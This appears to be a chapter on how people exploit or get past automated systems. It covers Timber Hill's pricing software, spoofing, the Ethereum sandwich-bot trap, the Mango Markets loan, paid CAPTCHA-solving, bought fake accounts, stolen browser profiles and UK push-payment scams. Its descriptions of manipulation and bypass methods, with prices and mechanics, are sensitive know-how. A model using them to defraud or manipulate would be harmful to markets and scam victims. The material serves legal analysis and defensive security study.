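Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the American broker Interactive Brokers, was a market maker on the Oslo Stock Exchange. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share all day, and earns the spread, the gap between its lower buying price and its higher selling price. Timber Hill used software to choose its prices and quantities. In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian online traders independently noticed that the software changed its prices in a strange way. *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a Financial Times report reprinted by AmCham Norway, names them as Peder Veiby and Svend Egil Larsen. Norway's supreme court, Norges Høyesterett (2012), later explained their method in detail.

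When somebody bought shares from Timber Hill, the software raised both its buying and selling prices, and when somebody sold, it lowered them. Market makers commonly do this, because a run of purchases suggests that the price is too low. But Timber Hill's software moved its prices after every trade, however small, even if the buyer took only part of what it had offered.

Suppose the software offers to buy a share at 99 kroner and sell it at 100, and moves both prices by one krone after each trade.

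| Trader's action | Price per share | Software's new prices (buying, selling) |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 100 | 100, 101 |
| Buys 10 shares | 101 | 101, 102 |
| Sells 1,010 shares | 101 | 100, 101 |

The trader pays 101,010 kroner and receives 102,010, a profit of 1,000. The ten shares earn nothing, because the trader buys and sells them at 101, but buying them raises the price at which the trader can sell the other thousand. Without that purchase, the trader would sell at 100 and break even. If the software instead moved its prices by one krone for every 1,000 shares traded, buying ten shares would raise its buying price only to 100.01. The profit would then be 10 kroner, less than a broker's fee.

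In the real trades, Veiby and Larsen usually made several small purchases before they sold. The software lowered its prices as they sold, so the last shares brought in less than the first. They also used the method in reverse, starting with a large sale and buying the shares back more cheaply. The method worked only in thinly traded shares, where few other people were likely to interfere, and they usually had to finish within minutes.

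Prosecutors charged one man with 42 episodes and the other with 30. The two made 243,000 and 156,442 kroner before brokers' fees, or roughly $75,000 in total at the exchange rates of the time. They averaged about 5,500 kroner an episode and lost money on some of their trades.

### The alarms and the trials

The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times. Staff discussed the trades repeatedly from December 2007 and assigned the case to an investigator in February 2008. A manager at the bank DnB NOR also contacted the exchange several times, because price swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's derivatives. On 14 March the price of another share, Odfjell, moved so sharply that the exchange briefly stopped trading in it. The last episode in the charges was on 31 March, more than four months after the first.

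In October 2010, Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to hand over 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the supreme court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades met the law's definition of market manipulation. The small purchases gave a false impression of demand for the shares, and the resulting prices were artificial. These prices lasted only minutes, but the European Union's highest court had ruled in 2011 that one second could be enough. Norwegian courts can, however, exempt conduct that falls within a law's wording if the legislature did not mean to punish it. Three judges applied this exemption, though Judge Webster, who wrote the main opinion, did so with some doubt.

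Webster gave weight to expert witnesses and others in the market who regarded the method as generally accepted. The two men had traded openly and given no false information. They were small traders, and because they usually left part of Timber Hill's offer untouched, the experts thought other investors had not taken the trades as a sign that the price was wrong. The trades had also improved the market, because Timber Hill no longer changed its prices after every small trade.

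She also argued on economic grounds that a company programming a trading robot may sensibly accept that some people will profit from its predictable behaviour, because a better program might cost more than it saves. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program.

Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, replied that the men had created artificial prices only to profit from them, and that they could have reported the fault to the financial regulator if they wanted to expose it. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a poor human trader, because a person trading this way would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program continued until somebody responsible for it discovered the fault.

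Tønder's last point weakens the majority's argument about openness, because openness protects a trader who can recognise what is happening. The exchange's alarms detected the pattern, but Timber Hill's pricing software kept responding to each trade in the same way. Tønder's point is a less convincing reason to punish Veiby and Larsen, because Timber Hill could have set a loss limit on its software or had somebody review its results every week.

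Larsen told the Financial Times that he was still beating trading algorithms in 2012. The bank UBS had forgotten to set a minimum price on one of them, and he bought some shares cheaply. UBS phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused.

### Spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. It works because many trading algorithms estimate demand from the orders waiting on an exchange. A simple measure is

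(*B* − *S*) / (*B* + *S*),

where *B* is the quantity that traders are offering to buy and *S* the quantity they are offering to sell. If both are 500, the measure is zero. A spoofer who adds orders to sell another 1,500 lowers it to −0.6. Algorithms that rely on it then predict a fall and reduce their own prices, which lets the spoofer buy cheaply and cancel the false orders. These orders cost almost nothing unless somebody accepts them first.

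In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which explicitly banned spoofing on American futures markets. The best-known offender is Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded contracts on the S&P 500 share index from his parents' house in west London. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the market moved, so other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them.

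British police arrested Sarao in 2015 at the request of the United States. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He admitted using false orders to mislead other traders about supply, and agreed to give up about $12.9 million. In January 2020, after he had helped the authorities, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

Sarao had run his program on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% and recovered much of the loss within half an hour. In a joint report that September, two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), blamed a different program. A large investor was using it to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate set to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. As other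 traders rapidly resold the contracts to one another, volume rose and the program sold faster.

The report did not mention Sarao, but five years later the CFTC accused him of contributing to the excess of sell orders that preceded the crash. His orders may have made the crash worse, but he had turned the program off a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point, and he spoofed on many other days without causing a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in 2017 that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash. The evidence favours a small role at most, though there is no way to test what would have happened without his orders.

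Veiby and Larsen bought the shares they ordered and could have been left holding them, whereas Sarao placed false orders that he did not want anyone to accept. American law treats such an order as deceptive, even if the only trader it misleads is a computer program. Norway is not necessarily more lenient, since the majority there relied so heavily on Veiby and Larsen's trades being real and open that it might well have convicted Sarao.

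### A trap for trading bots

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of three traders who used bots on Ethereum, a public network for cryptocurrency transactions. When a bot detected that someone was about to make a large purchase, it would buy first, wait for that purchase to push the price up, and sell immediately. Traders call this a sandwich attack because the bot trades just before and just after its victim.

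According to the prosecutors' account in DL News' *Court dispatch*, the brothers announced purchases as bait, and the bots put $25 million into tokens that few people traded. The brothers also ran some of Ethereum's validators, the computers that add blocks of transactions to the public record. A program called MEV-Boost was supposed to keep a block's contents secret until the validator had committed to it. A fault in checking the validator's signature let the brothers see the contents early and replace their purchases with sales. The bots were left with tokens they could not resell. The program's developers fixed the fault within 24 hours.

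Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, which requires a deception that matters to the victim's decision. According to Blockworks' opinion article *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, prosecutors argued that the brothers had posed as honest validators. The defence replied that a validator is just code and cannot pose as anything. Hardly anyone disputed what the brothers had done, but the jurors struggled to decide whether it was fraud, writing in one note that some of them had cried and many had not slept. They could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported.

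On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports her finding that the prosecution had not proved any material misrepresentation. The announced purchases were not promises to the bots. The false signature did not deceive the software in the legal sense because, as BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains, the program never checked the incorrect parts, so they could not have influenced what it did.

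Clarke did not decide whether the scheme was right or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not used. She noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against them. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment". American prosecutors generally cannot appeal when a judge acquits someone after a jury deadlocks, so this case is probably over.

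Her reasoning about the signature implies that if an owner's automated agent omits a check, an opponent who takes advantage of the omission may not have deceived the agent. A prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, had argued that the law should consider the bots' owners, who testified that they would have stopped the trades had they known what would happen. But the owners had left that decision to software, and they objected too late to change it.

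### The Mango Markets loan

Mango Markets was a lending and trading platform whose software issued loans without staff approval. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of its token, MNGO, by trading it on other platforms. Mango's software valued his holdings at the new price and let him withdraw about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies against them. When the price fell again, his collateral was worth far less than he had taken.

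Suppose someone holds a million tokens worth 3 cents each. If the price briefly rises to 90 cents, a lending program values them at $900,000 instead of $30,000, even though nobody would buy them all for close to that much. A human lender would probably ask why the price had risen thirtyfold that day.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the verdict in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud and cancelled the convictions on two other charges, which prosecutors could bring again. On wire fraud, the judge found no evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango, which had no terms forbidding what he did. He cancelled the other two convictions because the trial had taken place in the wrong district, so the ruling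 did not settle whether Eisenberg was guilty of those charges.

The judge did not accept that anything the software permitted was lawful. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), he considered Mango's design relevant to Eisenberg's dealings with Mango, but not to the trades that had moved the price elsewhere. Those trades could still be manipulation because of their effect on the wider market.

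Prosecutors have appealed Eisenberg's acquittal, claiming that the judge ignored critical evidence, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They could appeal, unlike in the Peraire-Bueno case, because a jury had already convicted him and an appeal court could restore its verdict. The appeal still seemed undecided in mid-November 2026.

The American and Norwegian judges reached similar results for different reasons. The judges in Oslo found that the conduct met the definition of manipulation but declined to punish it, while those in New York found no false statement that could support a fraud charge. Neither approach gives general permission to exploit algorithms. A platform can make fraud easier to prove by publishing clear terms that users must accept, and regulated exchanges already have rules against manipulation.

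### Predictable rules with money to spend

In each case, the opponent could influence something that the software treated as reliable information.

| Software | Rule | What the rule ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill's pricing program | Move both prices after any trade | The size of the trade |
| Algorithms that spoofers mislead | Treat waiting orders as demand or supply | Whether the trader means to cancel |
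| Ethereum trading bots | Buy ahead of a large purchase | Whether the purchase will happen |
| Mango Markets | Lend according to the market price | Whether the holding could be sold at that price |

Testing such a rule can be very cheap. In the Timber Hill example, a trader can buy ten shares at 100 kroner, see the prices change and sell the shares back at 100, so the test costs only the broker's fees. The card thief in section 3 had to spend a $10 stolen card on each test of a fraud detection system, and might not learn for days whether an investigator had noticed. On Ethereum, opponents can study a bot without trading at all, because the network publishes the bot's past transactions.

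The owner's loss depends on how much the software can spend before somebody intervenes. Timber Hill's opponents needed 72 episodes over more than four months to make about $75,000. The three traders on Ethereum lost more than 300 times as much in 12 seconds. Their rule was arguably no more foolish than Timber Hill's, but their bots could put millions of dollars into tokens that almost nobody wanted. A limit on how much of any thinly traded token a bot may hold would have reduced the loss, even if the owners had not foreseen this trap.

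### How market makers stayed profitable

Companies still made money with trading algorithms. Virtu Financial, a large American market maker, disclosed in 2014 that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days over five years. Virtu was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had presumably done better than most of its competitors. But its record would be almost impossible if opponents could routinely empty the accounts of such companies.

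Webster's remark about the cost of a perfect program helps to explain it. Suppose a market maker earns *h* on an ordinary trade and loses *L* on a trade with someone who has predicted its prices. If the predictors account for a share *α* of all trades, the market maker makes a profit as long as

(1 − *α*)*h* > *αL*, or *α* < *h* / (*h* + *L*).

If *h* is 1 krone and *L* is 20, the software can afford to lose on up to about 4.8% of its trades. Widening its spread raises that limit by increasing *h*, but customers may then go to a competitor. A maximum position reduces *L*, because the software stops buying before the loss becomes large. Timber Hill's rule change removed most of the gain from one method.

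Pricing in the losses is safe only while *α* stays fairly stable. Someone who finds a profitable flaw keeps using it, and others may copy them or, like Larsen and Veiby, find it independently. The market maker therefore has to notice when its losses are concentrated in a few shares or with a few opponents. In thinly traded shares, it may do so little ordinary business that a single opponent can make that business unprofitable.

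In 2017, Interactive Brokers announced that it would stop making markets in options, which had been Timber Hill's main business. Its founder, Thomas Peterffy, said that large trading firms were now paying brokers for small investors' orders, and that trading only with the sophisticated professionals who remained was unprofitable.

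## 2008 to 2026: the trade in ways past automated checks

Veiby and Larsen each had to work out for themselves how Timber Hill's software set its prices. Someone who finds a way past a website's checks can also sell it, so that buyers don't have to find one themselves. By the late 2000s some businesses did only this, solving puzzles for spammers or opening accounts by the thousand. Once anyone could pay to get past a check, its effectiveness depended largely on how much these businesses charged.

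### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

An attacker can get past a CAPTCHA, such as the distorted text that kept Igor's programs out of PayPal, by writing better software or hiring people to solve it. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) tested both methods in *Re: CAPTCHAs*.

Researchers paid $540 for a program that posted spam on web forums and could solve the CAPTCHAs of several popular forum packages. The packages' developers changed their puzzles, and by 2010 the program could solve the standard puzzle of only one major package. In most security contests, the attacker invents new variants and the defender has to recognise them. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the website can change its puzzle quickly and the attacker then needs new software.

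Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of the puzzles it attempts. If workers charge 50 cents per thousand puzzles solved, the program has to solve 20 million before it becomes cheaper, which takmore than 65 million attempts. The owner of a solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that software was "a big waste of time", and few programs kept working long enough to become cheaper than workers. One solver for a widely used CAPTCHA became public in December 2009, and the CAPTCHA's provider had changed the puzzle again within six weeks.

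Attackers could also get past CAPTCHAs by hiring people to solve them, since the puzzles are meant to stop only software. Motoyama and colleagues sent puzzles from 26 sources to eight commercial solving services for up to five months, usually one puzzle every five minutes. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Half the answers arrived within 14 seconds. Seven of the services got 86% to 89% right, and the eighth got about 80%. These figures are approximate because the researchers treated the services' most common answer to each puzzle as correct, and they found by manual checking that it was wrong about 8% of the time.

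The $20 service was hardly faster than one that charged a tenth as much, but its workers adapted better. When the researchers sent an unfamiliar puzzle that required picking out the pictures of cats, the $20 service's workers solved it 40% of the time, while those at most of the other services solved it less than 7% of the time.

To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent puzzles that asked for the current time. Of the 1,583 answers that gave a time, 78% matched the time zone that includes China. Pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as the services recruited in countries with lower wages.

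At $1 per thousand, a solved CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues used an earlier estimate that a spam email earned about $0.00001, though they cautioned that it came from a single study. At that rate, a spammer recovers the cost of a new email account's CAPTCHA after 100 messages. If the estimate is roughly right, a CAPTCHA will not stop a spammer who can send thousands of messages from each account, but it makes spam unprofitable if the email provider closes each account after 50. Motoyama and colleagues therefore recommended judging CAPTCHAs by how much they reduce an attacker's profit. Giving everyone a cheap test can also save the provider from having to use more expensive and annoying checks on every user.

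Software later caught up with people at solving CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) compares the two on several common types. Software solved 85% to 100% of the puzzles, mostly above 96%, while people solved 50% to 85%. Software was also much faster, except on a puzzle that asks users to pick out pictures. Both took about 18 seconds on that one, though people took 22 seconds when it was part of a more natural task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because their accuracy on distorted text was measured by how often they agreed with one another, in some cases including on capitalization.

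This undermines the argument that the contest favours the defender, which depended on each new puzzle requiring expensive new software. If one program can learn many kinds of puzzle cheaply, changing the puzzle gains the website little time. A harder puzzle may turn away people before it stops the software.

### Facebook's attempt to slow its attackers down

*Facebook Immune System* (2011), by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how the company defended itself against people who stole accounts, opened false ones or sent spam. The company's software made 25 billion checks a day and had to answer within 50 milliseconds when a user was waiting for the result. The paper divides each attack into four phases. Facebook tried to shorten the first two, when the attacker has the advantage, and lengthen the last two, when Facebook has it.

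| Phase | What is happening | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Facebook has not noticed the attack | Collected users' reports and looked for unusual patterns |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Installed new rules and models without restarting its systems |
| Defense | The response works, but the attackers don't know it | Hid the response |
| Mutate | The attackers are looking for a way round it | Relied on features that are expensive to change |

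One group of attackers took over accounts and sent the owners' friends links to false login pages. At first the messages had predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter. The attackers then added punctuation and images to disguise the text. Facebook began to consider the internet addresses the messages came from, as well as users' spam reports. The attackers could change a subject line with almost no effort, but to change addresses they needed networks of infected computers or other machines to relay their traffic.

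When Facebook suspected an account of sending such links, the sender could still see the messages but the recipients could not. This made testing harder. The attackers studied by Lowd and Meek needed to learn whether each test message had passed, and under this kind of block a failed message looks as if it got through. Attackers may eventually notice that nobody is clicking on the links. Hidden blocking can also harm honest users who are wrongly suspected, because they may not realise that friends are no longer receiving their messages, and so have no reason to complain.

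Stein and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy. They would rather deploy a model with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack had affected 1,000 users, than wait until tomorrow for one with a 1% rate, when the attack had affected 100,000. Facebook could respond this quickly partly because its users reported spam as soon as they saw it, whereas a card processor may wait months for a chargeback. The engineers, who were judging their own company's work, believed the system had helped make Facebook the safest place on the internet.

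### Buying 121,027 Twitter accounts

Fake accounts were also for sale. With Twitter's permission, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 of them from 27 sellers over ten months (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013). They paid between 1 and 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents. Sellers delivered 70% of the orders within a day, and prices barely changed.

Twitter tried to stop bulk registration by limiting how many accounts could come from one internet address before it demanded a CAPTCHA. The limit failed because account sellers had so many addresses, probably those of infected computers. One seller controlled an estimated 22,000 addresses on a single day. As a result, only 35% of the sellers' accounts had required a CAPTCHA. The sellers failed 92% of their attempts to solve the CAPTCHAs, but they could keep trying.

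Sellers also kept a stock of accounts. The typical account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one seller's accounts had a median age of 323 days. Sellers advertised age as an advantage, because platforms need stronger evidence before they close an older account. The shop in section 3 that trusted accounts older than 30 days would have faced the same trade in aged accounts. Twitter had suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive, since it mostly looked for spam and these accounts had not sent any.

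Thomas and colleagues used the accounts they had bought to train a model to recognise the sellers' registration software by signs such as patterns in the account names and how quickly it filled in the form. The model found several million more accounts. In a typical month, the 27 sellers had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam. Over a year they earned between $127,000 and $459,000.

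Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including those that had not yet sent spam. The owners of only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged that 93% of those requests came from fraudsters. The suspensions therefore probably affected very few honest users, although people who had stopped using their accounts would not have complained.

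The researchers immediately ordered more accounts, and 90% of the 14,067 they received were already suspended. One seller told them everybody's stock had gone. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879, of which 54% were suspended on arrival. The suspension had destroyed months of stock, but the sellers could still register new accounts. Thomas and colleagues had built their model to search registrations made before sellers could adapt to it, and they did not expect it to stay accurate once sellers knew how it worked.

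### Stolen browser profiles

A fake account has no history, so criminals who want to take money from a bank or shop often prefer a real person's account. Many websites protect these accounts with risk-based authentication, which compares each login with the customer's usual device and behaviour. It may check the browser version, installed fonts, location and typing speed. If the match is good, a password is enough; otherwise the website asks for further proof, such as a code from the customer's phone.

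Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, studied a Russian market that sold criminals what they needed to impersonate victims online. Malware on victims' computers copied their passwords, their cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a browser) and details of the device. The buyer received these together with software that imitated the victim's browser. The website's check was based on the assumption that attackers had to control a customer's computer to reproduce the customer's profile. Buyers didn't need that control, because the market's operators had it and sold them the profiles.

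The market offered about 262,000 profiles at prices from 70 cents to $96, with an average of $7.83. In a sample of 13,512, the average profile held 31 items such as logins for particular websites. The market claimed to sell each profile only once and to update it when the victim changed a password. Campobasso and Allodi could not confirm either claim or test how well the profiles worked, because they considered it unethical to buy any.

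The market had its own fraud checks. New customers needed an invitation, and when the researchers began copying its listings automatically, it closed five of their 11 accounts. The researchers avoided further bans by collecting data for fewer hours a day and making their program browse more like a person.

On 4 April 2023, police shut down Genesis Market, which sold the same kind of goods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, it had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers since March 2018, including over 80 million sets of login details. Britain's National Crime Agency said its prices ranged from 70 cents to several hundred dollars, with financial information in the most expensive profiles. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) reports that 17 countries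 took part in the operation and police arrested 119 people and searched 208 properties.

This went further than Twitter's suspension, because buyers now risked arrest as well as the purchase price. The authorities also gave the stolen login details to Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether criminals have their passwords. Changing a password helps only if the victim has also removed the malware, because the market had told buyers about new passwords as victims set them.

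The American announcement says investigators seized 11 web addresses and mentions hundreds of leads, but it does not estimate how much fraud the operation prevented. An estimate would require something like the researchers' second order of Twitter accounts, to show whether buyers could get similar profiles elsewhere and at what price. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, questions whether governments can make CAPTCHA-solving services much more expensive, and notes that a higher price would also hurt legitimate customers.

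### What the price of a bypass measures

The price of a bypass is part of *c*, the cost of an attempt in section 1's break-even rule, and a defender can look it up. The table combines the prices that Motoyama and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues, and Campobasso and Allodi recorded. These prices are too old to show what a criminal pays in 2026, but a defender can use them to compare checks.

| What the buyer gets | Years | Price of each |
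|---|---|---|
| Solved CAPTCHA | 2009–10 | $0.001–0.02 |
| Hotmail account | 2012–13 | $0.004–0.03 |
| Twitter account, email address not confirmed | 2012–13 | $0.03 on average |
| Twitter account, email address confirmed | 2012–13 | $0.047 on average |
| Facebook account without a phone check | 2012–13 | $0.10 |
| Facebook account with a phone check | 2012–13 | $0.45–1.50 |
| Stolen browser profile | 2019–20 | $7.83 on average |

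Confirming an email address added more than half to the price of a Twitter account, although criminals could buy email addresses in bulk. A phone check made a Facebook account at least four times as expensive. Google's phone checks had a similar effect. Before Google used them widely, a thousand Gmail accounts cost about $8, and by 2010 they were hard to find at any price. By 2012–13 sellers were again advertising Google accounts that had passed a phone check, for $30 to $500 per thousand. The check had not ended the trade, but it had made the accounts much more expensive. (The researchers did not buy any Google or Facebook accounts, so some of these offers may have been scams.)

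A higher price is therefore good evidence that a check works, provided that nothing else has changed, but other things often do change. The price of solving CAPTCHAs fell because the services found cheaper workers, even where the puzzles were just as hard. Prices can also include a large profit. In 2012–13, passing a phone check cost 10 to 25 cents, but Facebook accounts that had passed one sold for at least 35 cents more.

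Prices can also stay the same when a defence improves. Twitter's mass suspension did not noticeably raise the price of an account, but it greatly reduced the number that worked. If *m* is the price, *q* the share of accounts that work, *r* what a working account earns in a day and *T* the number of days before the platform closes it, a spammer makes a profit only while

*q* × *r* × *T* > *m*.

If an account cost 4 cents and earned 1 cent a day, a buyer whose accounts all worked would need each one to last more than four days to make a profit. When only 10% worked, just after the suspension, the working accounts would have had to last more than 40 days. Two weeks later, when 46% worked, they would have needed about nine. Sellers who replaced dead accounts for free would reduce these figures, but anyone looking only at the advertised price would have concluded that Twitter had achieved nothing.

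The formula also shows why Stein and colleagues wanted to catch fake accounts early. Halving *T* hurts the spammer as much as doubling the price, and the platform can reduce *T* without making registration harder for honest people.

How well a check deters attackers depends on how much it costs to beat compared with what they stand to gain. A check that costs $1 to beat will stop most spammers, whose accounts earn only a few cents, but will hardly deter a thief who can empty a bank account. Section 8 describes a payment platform where more expensive accounts drove fraudsters away.

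A defender can track these prices quite cheaply. At the median price of 4 cents, all the accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought would have cost about $5,000. They ordered every two weeks and checked how many accounts worked, so they could also see whether a defence was still effective long before buyers had sent any spam.

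## 2016 to 2026: scams in which the customer makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades a bank's real customer to send the money, rather than posing as the customer as the buyers of stolen browser profiles did. A bank transfer is a "push" payment because the payer tells the bank to send the money, whereas a shop uses a card number to pull money out of an account. Chip cards and online authentication had made stolen card details harder to use, which gave criminals a reason to try persuasion. In September 2016 the consumer group Which? formally complained to Britain's payments regulator that banks did too little for victims. By 2025 criminals were taking £576 million a year through these scams in Britain.

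### A call about a safe account

Suppose a retired teacher gets a phone call from a man who claims to work in her bank's fraud department. He says criminals have got into her account and she must move her £9,000 savings to a "safe account". She opens the bank's app and sends the money to an account he controls.

Most of what the bank's software checks is genuine. The customer is at home, using her own phone and fingerprint, and she approves the payment herself. Authentication correctly confirms that the right person is paying. A model trained to detect stolen passwords and unfamiliar devices will give the payment a low fraud score.

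Some signals remain. She has never paid this account before, the sum is unusually large, and she is on a phone call while using the app. The receiving bank may also know that the account is three weeks old and that money paid into it earlier left within minutes. The table uses invented percentages to show how such evidence adds up if one payment in 10,000 is a scam. Like Graham's spam filter, the calculation treats the signals as independent.

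| Signal | Share of scam payments | Share of honest payments | Chance of a scam, including the signals above |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | 90% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Unusually large sum | 60% | 5% | 2% |
| Customer is on a call | 40% | 2% | 30% |
| Recipient's account looks suspicious | 50% | 2% | 92% |

The first two signals also fit the deposit on a house, so a bank that blocked every payment with those two signals would be wrong 98% of the time. The other two help distinguish a scam from a legitimate payment, but her bank may have neither, because one comes from the phone and the other from another bank. Real signals overlap, so 92% is too high.

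A person who buys a non-existent phone from a fake seller produces much weaker evidence, because there is no call and the sum is ordinary. With only the first and last signals in the table, the chance of a scam is about 4%. According to UK Finance, purchase scams like this made up 71% of authorised push payment cases in 2025, with an average loss of £671.

The bank can ask the customer about the payment, but the scammer has usually prepared her for that. Criminals who pose as police officers, for example, ask victims to help with an undercover investigation into their own bank branch, which gives the victims a reason to distrust warnings from its staff. Mellon's investigators could settle a doubtful payment by telephoning the cardholder, but here the customer insists that the payment is genuine. In Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator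 commissioned, bank staff call changing her mind "breaking the spell". Section 9 describes similar persuasion used on AI agents.

### British losses since 2020

UK Finance has comparable figures for authorised scams only from 2020. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal makes the payment, for instance with a stolen card or password. The table is in millions of pounds.

| Year | Unauthorised, prevented | Unauthorised, lost | Authorised, lost | Authorised, returned to victims |
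|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,616 | 784 | 421 | 175 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 730 | 583 | 258 |
| 2022 | 1,168 | 727 | 485 | 286 |
| 2023 | 1,252 | 709 | 460 | 287 |
| 2024 | 1,510 | 744 | 484 | 272 |
| 2025 | 1,681 | 703 | 576 | 354 |

Between 2020 and 2025, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 10%, while losses from authorised scams rose by 37%. Authorised scams are 6% of all fraud cases, but their average loss is about £2,300, compared with £184 for unauthorised fraud. Banks say they stopped 70p of every pound of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, but UK Finance gives no such estimate for authorised scams.

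The figures for recent years can change. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported that authorised losses in 2024 were just over £450 million and that cases had fallen by 20%. UK Finance now puts the losses at £484 million, with almost no fall in cases.

The trend continued in the first half of 2026. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that authorised losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million. The Paypers' *UK Finance* reports that UK Finance believes better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards scams. That is plausible, but these totals, like the figures on chip cards, do not track individual criminals.

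### Name checks, warnings and delays

British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, and they tell the customer if the two differ. The largest banking groups, which together handled about 90% of the relevant payments, introduced it from 2020.

A name check helps when the victim means to pay an honest person, such as a builder, but a criminal has substituted another account number. It does not help when the victim knows the payee's name but has been deceived about what the money is for. UK Finance's eight types of scam fall into these two groups.

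| Losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected from an honest payee | 220 | 284 | 198 | 139 |
| Payment to a dishonest payee | 201 | 299 | 262 | 437 |

Cases of false invoices and changed payment details halved between 2020 and 2025, and losses from them fell by 40%. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 60% from their peak in 2021. UK Finance credits advertising campaigns and warnings that customers see while making a payment.

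These falls do not measure the effect of the name checks and warnings exactly, because no comparison group went without them. But losses fell for scams where a name check can help and more than doubled for those where it cannot, which suggests the checks had some effect. Part of the difference may be due to criminals switching from sending false invoices to advertising false investments.

Warnings also work less well against a dishonest payee, because the victim already trusts them. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, and romance scams involve almost ten payments on average. By the time the victim sends a large sum, the recipient is no longer a new payee.

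A delay gives the victim time to speak to somebody else before the money leaves. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Holds also delay some honest customers' payments. Frontier Economics describe one company that introduced payment holds together with new models, clearer name checks and more warnings. Its losses were about half of what it had forecast, but this comparison relies on the company's own forecast and does not isolate the effect of the holds.

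Bank branches have a more direct method, the Banking Protocol, under which staff call the police if they think a customer is being cheated. In April 2025 a couple who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. UK Finance says about 12,000 emergency calls under the scheme saved customers £58.8 million in 2025. But only 6% of authorised losses now come from payments made in branches, and more than half come from payments made in mobile apps, where no member of staff sees the customer.

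### Making the receiving bank pay

Many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code that began in 2019. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other companies refunded 17%. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

Since 7 October 2024, the sending bank has had to refund most consumers, very small businesses and charities that are tricked into sending money between British accounts. It must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the receiving bank. The bank can refuse customers who were grossly careless, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

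Suppose a bank could prevent £3 million of scams against other banks' customers by spending £1 million on checking its new accounts. Before the rule, it would have lost that £1 million. Now, if all the victims would have received refunds, it saves £1.5 million in payments to the other banks and comes out £500,000 ahead. But the rule weakens the incentive to prevent scams for a sending bank that used to refund everything, because preventing a £9,000 scam now saves it £4,500 instead of £9,000.

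The banks that Frontier Economics studied strengthened their checks on outgoing payments. They also monitored incoming payments more closely and bought data on accounts that might belong to mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. One bank that already refunded its customers said it would not otherwise have made major changes to its mule controls at that time.

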